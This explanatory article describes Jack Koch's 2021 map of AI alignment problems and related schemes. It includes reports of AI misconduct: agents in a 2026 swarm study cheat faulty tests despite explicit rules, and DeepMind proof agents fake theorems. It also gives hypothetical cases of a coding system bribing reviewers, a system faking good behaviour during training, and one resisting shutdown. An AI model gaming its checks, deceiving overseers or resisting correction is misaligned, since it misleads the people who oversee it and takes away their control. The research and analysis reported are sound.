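# Jack Koch's 2021 map of AI existential safety and alignment

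## What Koch's map is and how to read it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. AI existential safety is the problem of keeping AI from causing human extinction. Researchers in both areas publish in technical papers, talks and forum posts, and they often use the same word for different problems. In 2021 Jack Koch tried to organize this literature in *Mapping the Conceptual Territory in AI Existential Safety and Alignment*, a long post built around a tree diagram with "make AI go well" at the top and smaller problems branching off below.

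Koch wrote for newcomers and was close to being one himself, since he says at the end that the exercise was helping him think about questions for his own research. He wanted the map to help someone reading a new paper or forum post form some idea of how it might help the deployment of AI go well for humanity. He published the post on his own blog and on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment. Koch had a draft by the end of 2020, since he added two notes dated 30 December of that year with feedback from Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the writer of the weekly Alignment Newsletter.

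### Where the tree comes from

The tree is mostly the work of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who presented it at the Effective Altruism Global conference in 2019. He posted the overview slide that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019) to show how his own research fitted into the larger project, and highlighted the boxes where he spent most of his time. The talk is also known as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), dated 3 April, so later writers often cite it as a 2020 talk. Koch stresses that his version differs only marginally from Christiano's.

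This origin explains the tree's lopsided shape. The branch leading to supervising machine learning systems, which was Christiano's subject, runs many levels deep, while all of AI governance gets little more than a box. A branch's depth reflects one researcher's interests and is a poor guide to how much the problem matters.

Koch's other main source was Shah's 2020 survey talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, which covers about two years of conceptual work on problems and proposed solutions. Safe exploration (letting a system learn by trial without dangerous trials) seemed relevant to Shah, but he did not know where it fitted. He also set aside interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, because it helps with nearly everything. People who understand a system can give it better feedback and find the situations in which it would behave badly. Christiano and Koch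 list transparency, which is closely related, among the techniques for one problem near the bottom of the tree. Shah's reason for setting interpretability aside points to a limitation of any tree, which has one place for each topic even though some research serves several branches.

### Two possible goals

Koch begins by separating two aims: reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity, and getting the best possible outcome from AI. Survival is necessary for a good future but does not guarantee one. In *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), he had described the researcher Andrew Critch's preference for using "existential risk" to mean only extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older, broader usage also includes any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The two aims are closer together under Bostrom's usage, because a future in which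 humanity survives but remains stuck in a bad system counts as an existential catastrophe.

The choice of aim matters most for the branch "make AI competent". A system that can do very little doesn't threaten humanity's existence, and Koch thought this was true of the machine learning systems of his day. More competent systems can do more damage when someone or something applies their competence badly, but AI also has to be competent to bring any benefits. Competence therefore belongs on a tree whose top goal is "make AI go well", though it would appear mostly as a source of danger on a tree headed "avoid extinction". Koch credits this point to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 report by Critch and David Krueger. He adds that competence is rarely where safety-minded effort makes the most difference, since most AI research already goes into it.

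### The branches

With the top goal settled, the main positions in Koch's version are these:

- Make AI go well
  - Make AI competent
  - Cope with the impacts of AI
  - Deconfusion research
  - Delegation
    - Single/single delegation (alignment)
      - Pay the alignment tax
      - Reduce the alignment tax
        - Advance alignable algorithms
        - Make existing algorithms alignable
          - Planning
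          - Deduction
          - Learning
            - Outer alignment
            - Objective robustness

**Competence** includes one item that bears directly on safety, capability robustness, which is a model's ability to keep pursuing its goal competently in situations unlike its training. Evan Hubinger, whose terminology Koch adopts lower down, counts it as part of alignment in the full sense. Koch follows Christiano in leaving it with competence and thinks the choice matters little, because AI needs both the right aims and the ability to carry them out reliably. Shah gave a reason for separating competence from alignment when he reviewed Christiano's slide in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (2019). He hopes a system with the right motivation will check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so flaws in its abilities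 should matter less than flaws in its motives.

**Coping with impacts** is roughly what others call AI policy or governance, and Koch mostly leaves it aside. Shah noticed that governance work appears in two places on the slide, since some of it helps society cope with AI and some helps developers bear the extra cost of making AI safe. His example was the worry over publishing GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in 2019. That worry led researchers to develop ways of detecting machine-written text, which he put under bearing the cost, and to coordinate on when to hold a model back, which he put under coping. A reader placing a governance paper on the map has to check whether it helps with one of these or both.

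**Deconfusion research** makes a concept clear enough to reason about, but does not itself produce a safe system. Koch takes the term from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI compares the situation to wanting to land on the Moon before anyone has worked out Newtonian mechanics or calculus, when people cannot yet ask the right engineering questions. Its work on embedded agency is typical. Standard models of a learning agent put the agent outside its environment, receiving observations and sending back actions, but any real agent is part of the world it acts on. Shah notes that many philosophical problems follow from this. Koch also classes ARCHES and the theory of mesa-optimization as deconfusion. Mesa-optimization reappears near the bottom of the tree as a practical problem.

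**Delegation** means handing a task from one or more people to one or more AI systems. The term comes from ARCHES. When most researchers talk about alignment, they have in mind "single/single" delegation, with one person and one system. Koch wanted the wider heading because systems that each serve their own user well can still do harm through their combined effects.

### What an aligned system does

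The tree uses "alignment" in Christiano's narrow sense, *intent alignment*. An AI system is intent-aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it fails. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Learning more about the operator's tastes would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

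This definition allows alignment and competence to sit on separate branches of the tree. If "aligned" meant actually doing what people want, an aligned system would need both good motives and good abilities, and the two boxes would become one. Koch also sees the definition as more practical, because checking that a system is trying to help looks hard, but checking that it shares all of a person's ultimate values looks much harder.

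The definition's weak point is the word "trying". Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply ideas such as intention or motive to an AI system. He argues that a system's motive cannot be inferred from the objective it was trained on, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and it would be wrong to conclude that this is what motivates them. Koch accepts the difficulty and lists intent alignment itself as a concept that needs deconfusion.

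### From the alignment tax to learning

Below single/single delegation, the tree covers the *alignment tax*, Christiano's term for the extra cost of insisting on alignment. Developers and governments can agree to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it. Researchers can either improve easily aligned algorithms until they compete with the rest or find ways to align the algorithms people already use. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the tax draws the same division and cites Christiano's talk. Christiano's slide applies the tax only to alignment. Shah expected that coping with impacts would need extra work too, and attributed the omission to lack of space.

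The kind of AI being built matters only at the next level. Christiano names planning, deduction and learning as types of algorithm to align, and says he mostly has learning in mind. Koch suggests that a planning system may go wrong by evaluating its options against a standard that differs from what people want, or by relying on a mistaken theory of rational choice.

Deduction puzzled Koch because a valid deductive process can reach only the theorems that follow from its axioms and rules. He could not see what it would mean for such a process to be misaligned, and he wondered whether Christiano had meant induction. Shah, in one of the December notes, was fairly confident that Christiano meant deduction. He agreed that any fault would lie in the axioms and rules, but compared this to a system that maximizes its reward perfectly, where the whole fault lies in the reward someone chose. That is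 the standard argument for AI risk. He thought a theorem-prover was probably harmless because it takes no high-impact actions in the world. His reply is convincing as far as it goes, and it brings deduction under the same general worry as learning, that people cannot yet reliably translate what they want into instructions a machine will follow. Shah was less sure that the upper levels of the tree would suit a world whose powerful systems ran mainly on deduction.

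The learning branch of the tree splits according to where a mismatch can arise. Training selects a model by some *base objective*, such as a reward function. *Outer alignment* is the match between the base objective and what people want. The trained model's *behavioral objective* is the objective it appears to pursue, judging from its behavior. *Objective robustness* is the match between the behavioral objective and the base objective, including in situations unlike training.

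Koch redrew this part of the tree to follow one by Hubinger, in which the arrows mean that solving all of a problem's direct subproblems should solve the problem, though there may be other ways to solve it. Koch states this rule only for Hubinger's tree. Paying the alignment tax and reducing it, for example, are partial substitutes, since a large enough reduction leaves little to pay, so it would be a mistake to read every set of branches as a checklist.

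For example, a paper on teaching a robot from human demonstrations would fall under "learning from a teacher", which Christiano puts under outer alignment. From there, the path up the tree goes through "learning", "making existing algorithms alignable", "reducing the alignment tax" and "single/single delegation" to "making AI go well". This path explains how the paper could be relevant. The boxes beside it show which problems would remain even if the method worked perfectly. The robot might still pursue the wrong goal in an unfamiliar building, and nobody would have learned anything about how society should cope with millions of such robots.

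### Koch's three changes

Measured against Christiano's slide, Koch's version differs in three places:

1. He added deconfusion research. It corresponds to a category in Shah's survey that asks what is going on with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the first place.
2. He put alignment under delegation. On Christiano's slide, alignment stands directly under "make AI go well", beside competence and coping with impacts.
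3. He put objective robustness where Christiano had inner alignment. Following Hubinger, Koch keeps "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves run a search for ways to achieve some objective.

The change to inner alignment is the one most likely to confuse a reader who moves between the sources. In his talk, Christiano describes inner alignment as making sure that the trained system robustly pursues its objective, which Koch calls objective robustness. Shah's talk uses the term more narrowly and, like Koch, ties it to mesa-optimization.

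### A map of problems, not of catastrophes

Koch's tree sorts problems and the research on them. It contains no *threat models*, meaning accounts of how a catastrophe would unfold. By contrast, *AI Risk Intro 2: Solving the Problem*, an introduction to the field on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a scheme by the researcher Neel Nanda to classify work. One category in that scheme is work that starts from a specific story of how AGI might lead to a very bad future and then tries to keep that story from coming true.

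Shah's talk includes brief sketches of such stories. In one, AI gives rival states increasingly effective ways of fighting, until a conflict grows large enough to threaten extinction. In another, technology advances faster than people can adjust, and they permanently lock in poor values. Koch's tree has a place for work on either problem under coping with impacts, but it does not show how either would happen. It likewise includes inner and outer alignment as problems to solve. To explain how a failure of objective robustness leads to disaster, someone has to add what wrong goal the system learned, how much power it had and why nobody stopped it. Koch does not try to do this. He refers readers who doubt that advanced AI could threaten humanity to Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, and from there on assumes that it could.

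So two papers can share a box even if they were written out of concern about quite different events. A paper about whether a particular catastrophe is likely has no obvious box, though a few such papers would fit under deconfusion, since Koch puts ARCHES there.

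## Deciding which branch a problem belongs to

Koch gives no procedure for placing a problem on the tree, but its branches suggest four questions. A reader can take them in this order and stop at the first that fits:

1. Is the concept itself unclear? If so, the work is deconfusion research.
2. Is the system trying to do what its operator wants, and failing? That is a problem of competence.
3. Would the harm remain if every system did what its own user wanted? If so, the problem lies in delegation among several people or systems, or in coping with AI's impacts.
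4. If none of these applies, the problem is one of single/single alignment.

The order of the questions matters because the later ones use words whose meaning the first one tests. Nobody can judge whether a system is "trying" until "trying" has a definite meaning for machines.

### Unclear concepts and failed attempts

Deconfusion research does not itself produce a safe system, so a practical test is whether a complete solution would give engineers anything to build. Koch's examples of deconfusion include Eric Drexler's work on comprehensive AI services, which considers whether general AI might arrive as many bounded services rather than as a single agent. Some work passes the test only in part. Koch discusses decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, under aligning planning algorithms, but adds that it could also count as deconfusion.

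The question about competence is easy to apply to an assistant that misreads an instruction and books the wrong flight. It is harder to apply when a system fails to understand what people value. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's definition of alignment, objected that it treats two urgent problems as matters of competence: helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities. Shah thought a well-motivated system would easily see that it should help with the first problem and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. He was less optimistic about manipulation, because resisting it probably takes a lot of competence and the system can't put off resisting until it has that competence. Dai then asked how a system could recognize a high-impact action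 before it knew what people valued, since impact is relative to values. Shah's replies don't resolve that difficulty, so classifying a problem as one of competence doesn't show that it can wait.

### Which sense of alignment

The remaining questions depend on what a source means by "aligned". David Krueger wrote *disambiguating alignment and related notions* after discovering that he and a friend had been using "value aligned" in different senses. Koch reproduces Krueger's definitions. In the comments, Krueger discusses a personal assistant program whose user asks it to invest some money. The same example can be used to compare all four senses.

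| Sense | Condition | When the investing assistant qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | The system and the user have the same terminal values, the things they value for their own sake | It cares about everything the user cares about, most of which has nothing to do with money |
| Parochial | The system's terminal values are to accomplish the task according to the user's preferences within that task's domain | It invests as the user likes, though it might manipulate the stock market if it saw how |
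| Sufficient | Optimizing the system's terminal values would not create a significant existential risk, as the user defines one | It would never endanger humanity, though it might invest badly |
| Intent | The system is trying to do what the user wants | It tries to invest as the user wants, though it might misjudge how much risk the user will accept |

A parochially aligned assistant and a sufficiently aligned one could behave identically for years. In his comments, Krueger distinguishes them by why they leave the market alone. If the assistant knows it could manipulate prices but doesn't want to, it is closer to sufficient alignment. If it hasn't thought of manipulating them, or its developers have confined it too well for it to do so, it is closer to parochial alignment. Krueger and his friend agreed that a superintelligent system with only parochial alignment would not be safe by default,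 though outside restrictions might make it safe.

Holistic alignment means that a system has "the same values" as its user, by which Krueger meant that it ranks states of the world in the same way. An assistant that is holistically aligned with a user who wants to be rich therefore wants the user to be rich. One commenter misread the phrase as meaning that the system would want for itself whatever the user wants for himself.

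According to Koch, holistic alignment implies parochial alignment for any task. He thinks Christiano would consider an intent-aligned system very likely to be sufficiently aligned, though others may disagree. Sufficient alignment doesn't guarantee a useful system, since a program can be harmless and still bad at its job. Koch also objects that Krueger defines every sense of alignment only for agents, when the first general AI might not be an agent.

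The choice of definition can move a problem to another branch. Krueger compares terminal values to a reward function, which programmers know because they wrote it. On that reading, a system with the right reward function that ends up pursuing something else has a capability problem, and one reply in the discussion classes it that way. Koch would put it under objective robustness, which is part of alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that work that promotes alignment in one sense can be counterproductive in another, partly because researchers have different threats in mind.

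### Does alignment bring corrigibility?

A corrigible system does not interfere when people try to correct it or fix mistakes they made in building it. Shah uses "corrigibility" as another name for intent alignment in his talk, but Koch separates the two. Koch claims that an intent-aligned system will do its best to be corrigible if it is capable enough to work out that people want this. He denies that a corrigible system must be intent-aligned, because he can imagine one that accepts correction without trying to do what anyone wants.

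The first claim depends on the operator wanting a correctable system. An operator might instead want one that no court or regulator could switch off, and a system that served this wish would be intent-aligned with its operator while resisting everyone else. The claim also depends heavily on the condition about capability. A system could be as wrong about correction as Christiano's well-meaning assistant was about apples. For example, it might decide that its operator is about to shut it down because of a misunderstanding and would later thank it for refusing. It would then be trying to help while blocking the step that could reveal its error.

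Shah's talk describes a mechanism that supports Koch. In an assistance game, a formal model of value learning, a human knows the true reward function but can't state it, and the machine has to infer it. If the human tries to shut the machine down, the machine concludes that it has been doing a poor job of helping and allows the shutdown. It reasons this way because it is uncertain about what the human wants, so a machine that is confident in a wrong answer has less reason to allow the shutdown.

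Koch's second claim, that corrigibility does not entail intent alignment, is safer. A chess program never resists being closed, yet it isn't trying to help the user. Christiano argues that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible and benign over time, but this is only a tendency, so he and Koch can both be right. Koch goes too far only when he concludes that corrigibility is necessary for intent alignment. His argument shows this for systems that understand the operator's wish to correct them, but a weaker system might be trying to help without understanding that wish.

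### When aligned systems cause harm together

The question about harm that remains after alignment comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), where Critch and Krueger classify delegation by the number of people and AI systems involved. The number of people comes first, so "multi/single" means several people delegating to one AI system. A company can count as a single person if it is organized well enough for a system to model it as one.

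Suppose a developer learns to delegate reliably to one powerful system. Critch and Krueger's *multiplicity thesis* is that there will soon be several stakeholders and many systems. Outsiders will want to own the system or share control of it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also sell copies for profit, and rival groups will try to reproduce what the system can do. If the thesis is right, a solution to the single/single case will soon have to work in a multi/multi world.

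Harm can then arise without any system disobeying its user. In *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Koch reports Critch's analogy to pollution, in which each driver gets to work on time and no car malfunctions, but everyone is exposed to the exhaust. ARCHES adds the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms. It also describes a case in which one group deploys a system that lacks some key ability and a second group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. That case supports the claim less well, because nobody has tried to align the combined system and it would probably be misaligned. The pollution and trading examples support it better, but neither shows how the damage would grow large enough to cause extinction.

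Critch and Krueger also give the Montreal Protocol as opposing evidence. Governments signed this ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and perhaps people could coordinate the use of powerful AI equally well. Critch and Krueger don't predict whether people will, but they recommend technical work on the multi/multi case as a precaution. In a podcast that Koch quotes, Critch adds that companies can't sell a powerful system that nobody can direct, so solving single/single alignment will also release powerful systems into the economy, leaving little time to prepare for how they interact.

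These dangers were Koch's main reason for making alignment a special case of delegation. He also found it unclear what it would mean to align many systems with many people whose interests conflict. But people have some idea of what it means for one group to delegate to another, because organizations do it all the time.

Shah replied to this part of the post in one of the December 2020 notes that Koch printed. He agreed that single/single alignment does not guarantee a good outcome, but gave three reasons for focusing on it. First, it is a crisper technical problem, since researchers can study a system in its training environment without predicting what governments will do. Second, solving it would help with the wider problem, because people who want fairness among many parties would benefit from a system that aims at the human conception of fairness. Third, he expected governments, courts,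 police and antitrust law to handle the rest better than technical research could. He guessed that Critch would disagree most with the third point, but wasn't sure why.

An exchange under Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) suggests the reason. Christiano wrote that once single/single alignment works, there are default ways to extend it. Firms and governments can use aligned systems as they use other tools, and systems that represent individuals can deal with each other in markets or democracies. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful servant doesn't make society healthier and could hasten its destruction. He wants developers to build systems that fit into society from the start and are structured to be transparent and visibly fair to outsiders. If he is right, part of what Shah would leave to institutions is a design problem that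 engineers have to solve before deployment. Critch assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than misalignment between individual systems and their users or creators.

Koch read this as a disagreement more about priorities than about concepts. It still affects where a reader looks for work on multi/multi problems, because Christiano's diagram, as Shah notes, puts them under coping with impacts. On Koch's tree, a method for making several companies' systems cooperate safely belongs under delegation, while a proposed antitrust rule belongs under coping.

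### Cheating in agent swarms

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026) looks at first like a study of a multi-agent problem of the kind Critch describes. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed agents not to bypass tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to write ABORT with an explanation if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents therefore failed the test or reported it, so any agent that passed had cheated.

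Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16. Each team shared a record of its members' code from the previous round, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

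Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors. No label marked any of the code as accepted. On the first problem, where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Where honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

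This study belongs under single/single alignment according to the sorting questions, even though it involves thousands of agents. The operator had forbidden the cheat, so if every agent had done what its operator wanted, there would have been no cheating to spread. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly demonstrated this by reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The study is therefore poor evidence that individually aligned systems can do harm together.

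One could argue for the competence branch instead. In their reasoning, agents often cited the earlier acceptance as grounds for copying the cheat. Even among lone agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. An agent that sincerely took this as permission would be trying to do what its operator wanted but misjudging what that was, like the assistant with the apples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, and the written rule was clear. Vaid offers a second explanation, that the record showed agents a method that worked.

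The group setting still matters for testing. Testing gpt-5.6-luna one agent at a time would have suggested that it seldom cheats, and would have missed what it does after seeing another agent's accepted cheat. Vaid recommends that evaluations of frontier models let agents see other agents' graded work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often one arises in real deployments. They also cover only programming problems with one faulty test.

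A similar pattern has been reported outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes research agents working on mathematical proofs in September 2026. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones. In another incident, undesired behavior seems to have spread among agents through a message board. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, those agents would probably not have discovered the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Contact with other agents may have strengthened an existing tendency, which is another reason to file such cases under alignment.

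### Problems without a clear box

Shah covers several methods that aim to prevent a catastrophe even if the system has bad motives. Impact regularization penalizes a system for having large effects on the world, so that it might advise on new laws but couldn't engineer a pandemic. An oracle can only answer questions. Boxing cuts a system off from the outside world while it runs, and one proposal also keeps the human user in the box until the system has shut down. These methods fall outside intent alignment because they don't make a system try to do what people want. They don't make it more competent either.

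Koch's wider heading, single/single delegation, could have included containment methods. Critch and Krueger hold that successful delegation requires people to understand a system, instruct it, and keep or regain control when understanding and instruction fail. Containment helps with the last of these. But Koch treats single/single delegation as equivalent to alignment and takes the boxes beneath it from Christiano, whose definition of alignment leaves out containment.

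Koch's map has no box for forecasting either. Shah's examples are disputes over whether AI progress will jump suddenly, whether advanced AI will be one agent or many services, and whether more computing power is enough to reach it. The answers affect which research is worth doing, since many agendas make sense only in some futures. Deconfusion is the closest branch, but a forecaster may have clear concepts and still lack data.

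Krueger has since pointed out another gap in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, where he separates alignment from *assurance*, the problem of telling whether a system is aligned. He thinks assurance could be much harder. A developer might align a system without being able to prove it, or fail without noticing. Techniques for checking systems appear near the bottom of Koch's tree, but only as ways to achieve objective robustness, so a paper on how outsiders could verify a company's claims would have no obvious place.

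Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the field differently, into four areas of risk. In *misuse*, a user has the system cause harm against the developer's intent. In *misalignment*, the system itself knowingly causes such harm. In *mistakes*, the system doesn't know that its outputs will cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* involve several people, organizations or systems, and changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

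Mistakes correspond roughly to Koch's competence branch. Structural risks correspond to the other kinds of delegation, and Shah and colleagues say that most of the multi/multi harms in ARCHES would be structural risks. They leave these risks out of their paper, partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. Shah defended much the same division of labor in his note to Koch.

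The two schemes differ most on misuse. A system that helps a hacker attack a power station is doing what its user wants, so by Christiano's definition it is aligned with that user. Because the harm remains despite alignment, the case belongs under coping with impacts. Shah and colleagues, however, go by the developer's intent, and they list training a model to refuse harmful requests among their defenses. On Koch's tree, such a refusal looks like a failure to serve the operator, unless the reader treats the developer as the operator. The reader therefore has to decide whether the user's or the developer's wishes count before placing a paper on refusals.

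The DeepMind paper also includes containment. Its second line of defense against misalignment treats the model as an untrusted insider and uses monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage. Containment is included because the scheme groups risks by the defenses that work against them. Shah and colleagues say that the four areas overlap, leave out some risks, and are not intended as a categorization. Both schemes classify Vaid's swarm the same way. It is a case of misalignment, not structural risk, because the agents broke an explicit rule and a better-aligned model did not.

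## Telling an outer alignment failure from an inner one

Koch explains the lowest part of his tree with an example about a maze. A developer trains an agent to run mazes and rewards it each time it reaches the end, which is always marked by a red arrow. The developer then tests it in mazes where the arrow is somewhere else. The agent might go to the end or to the arrow. Nobody watching it in training could have predicted which, because the two were always in the same place.

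The base objective here is to finish the maze, since that earns the reward. If the agent runs to the arrow instead, its behavioral objective is "reach the red arrow". Koch and Hubinger formally define the behavioral objective as the objective that perfect *inverse reinforcement learning* would recover. This method works backwards from behavior to the reward that would explain it. The agent has a mesa-objective only if it is a mesa-optimizer. For example, the network might have learned to search the corridors systematically for a path to the arrow, and reaching the arrow would then be the objective of that search. A network that had only learned a habit of heading for red things could behave the same way without having a mesa-objective.

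### Hubinger's three implications

Hubinger connects these ideas in three steps:

1. If a mesa-optimizer is inner-aligned, it is objective-robust.
2. If the base objective is outer-aligned and the model is objective-robust, the model is intent-aligned.
3. If the model is intent-aligned and capability-robust, it is aligned in the full sense, so it doesn't take actions that people would judge bad or catastrophic.

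The implications hold in one direction only. An agent with a reliable habit of heading for the exit is objective-robust, even though it runs no search that could be aligned. Under Hubinger's narrow definition, a complete solution to inner alignment would not fix an agent that follows red arrows out of habit, so Koch replaced Christiano's "inner alignment" box with "objective robustness". The third step shows that outer and inner alignment together are not enough for safety, since an agent heading for the right place can still crash on the way.

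*Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a forum post on Hubinger's scheme, objects to the second step. Because the behavioral objective comes from what a system does, "intent" alignment is then about the system's effects. The post proposes defining intent by the mesa-objective, so that outer and inner alignment together would give intent alignment and the objective robustness box could be removed. One reply points out that, under this definition, people without a mesa-objective could not act intentionally, yet human goals may be a messier mix of competing drives. That is a good reason to keep Koch's wider box, since the goals of AI systems may be messy too.

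Many later writers still use "inner misalignment" in Christiano's wider sense.

### Scoring the bad behavior

In clear cases, we can tell the two failures apart by asking how the training reward would score the bad behavior. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) state the main contrast in a footnote in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When the reward is wrong, the model does something unintended but still scores highly, whereas when objective robustness fails, the model scores poorly because it is pursuing something else. A model can also score poorly because it is incompetent, so when the score is low, we also need to check how capably the model acted.

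| Score on the training reward | Behavior | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| High | Competent but unwanted | Outer alignment |
| Low | Competent, with a different goal | Objective robustness |
| Low | Incompetent | Capability robustness |

A well-known example of the first row is a boat-racing agent that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points. The agent circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. It scored highly, so the fault lay in the reward.

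*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that illustrates both of the other rows. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know at first, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing it for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then swapped in an "anti-expert" that took the spheres in a wrong order. The agent could see its past rewards, but it still followed the anti-expert skillfully past every obstacle while its reward fell further below zero. This is a failure of objective robustness. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability robustness.

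The competent failure, following the anti-expert, was worse than having no skill at all, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends this game with a reward of 0 or 1. Koch and his co-authors treat the two failures separately for the same reason. An incompetent system can cause accidents, but a capable one with the wrong goal can use everything it has learned to reach a bad result.

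### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

Koch's map described objective robustness before anyone had deliberately produced a failure of it. In 2021, he and his co-authors published what they believed were the first explicit demonstrations of such failures. They trained agents on games adapted from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few levels.

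In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The researchers trained it on ordinary levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, though it sometimes bumped into it by accident. It still handled the obstacles well, which suggests a failure of objective robustness.

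The team also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even 2% made the failure much rarer. Shah, Varma and colleagues also found that more varied training on CoinRun prevented the problem. The fix was easy because the researchers already knew that the coin's position mattered. Developers of a system for general use would have to guess which constant features of its training might later change.

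The paper credits the idea for its first maze to Hubinger, who proposed a maze test with a green arrow at the exit. In the team's version, the agent trained in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.

In the second maze, position gave no clue. The agent learned to find a yellow gem placed at random, and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it almost always went for the star, choosing color over shape. The scoring test is inconclusive here, because the training reward was for yellow gems and the new maze had none. The star would be the wrong choice for a machine meant to collect gems, but the training didn't establish whether color or shape mattered.

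The remaining game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. This case is closer to everyday tasks than CoinRun because the wrong goal was a useful step towards the right one and didn't just happen to coincide with it.

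When the work appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022, the authors had dropped "objective robustness" from the title and renamed it *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They say that the experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent can run to the right-hand wall without performing any internal search, and nobody had found one in these networks.

Shah and colleagues widened the definition of goal misgeneralization to cover any learning system, and required that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, for example after a little extra tuning. In one case, they showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask for. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?"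 before answering. It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if the task were to ask at least one question first. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their demonstrations were built to produce the failure, so they show that it can happen but not how often.

### Where the test gives no answer

One weakness of the test, as the second maze shows, is that the reward may be undefined in the new situation. This matters more when the reward comes from human judgment. Shah and colleagues imagine a company that trains an AI system to write changes to computer programs. Human programmers compare the proposed changes and click "merge" on the good ones. The system learns to pursue clicks on that button, and once it is capable enough, it steals money and bribes people to click.

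If the training reward was "a human clicks merge", the bribes score highly and outer alignment failed. If it was "a programmer finds the change useful", the bribes score badly and objective robustness failed. Both descriptions of the reward fit what happened in training, because nobody was taking bribes then.

Shah later gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a similar case, in which people were forced to merge useless changes all day. Most called it outer misalignment. He then added that the system had noticed it was in training and had written useful code only to win its overseers' trust. Almost all called this inner misalignment, although it was the same story with more detail. Shah concluded that people shouldn't try to classify every failure as outer or inner, though he still considers the boat and CoinRun clear cases. He prefers to use the distinction for planning, where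 developers decide what good feedback is, build a process that gives it, and then look for situations where the system would still behave badly.

Sometimes it is unclear how a behavior would have been rewarded, even in situations like those in training. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and did the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were inconsistent. Without the ratings, we can't tell whether the problem was a bad reward or a bad generalization.

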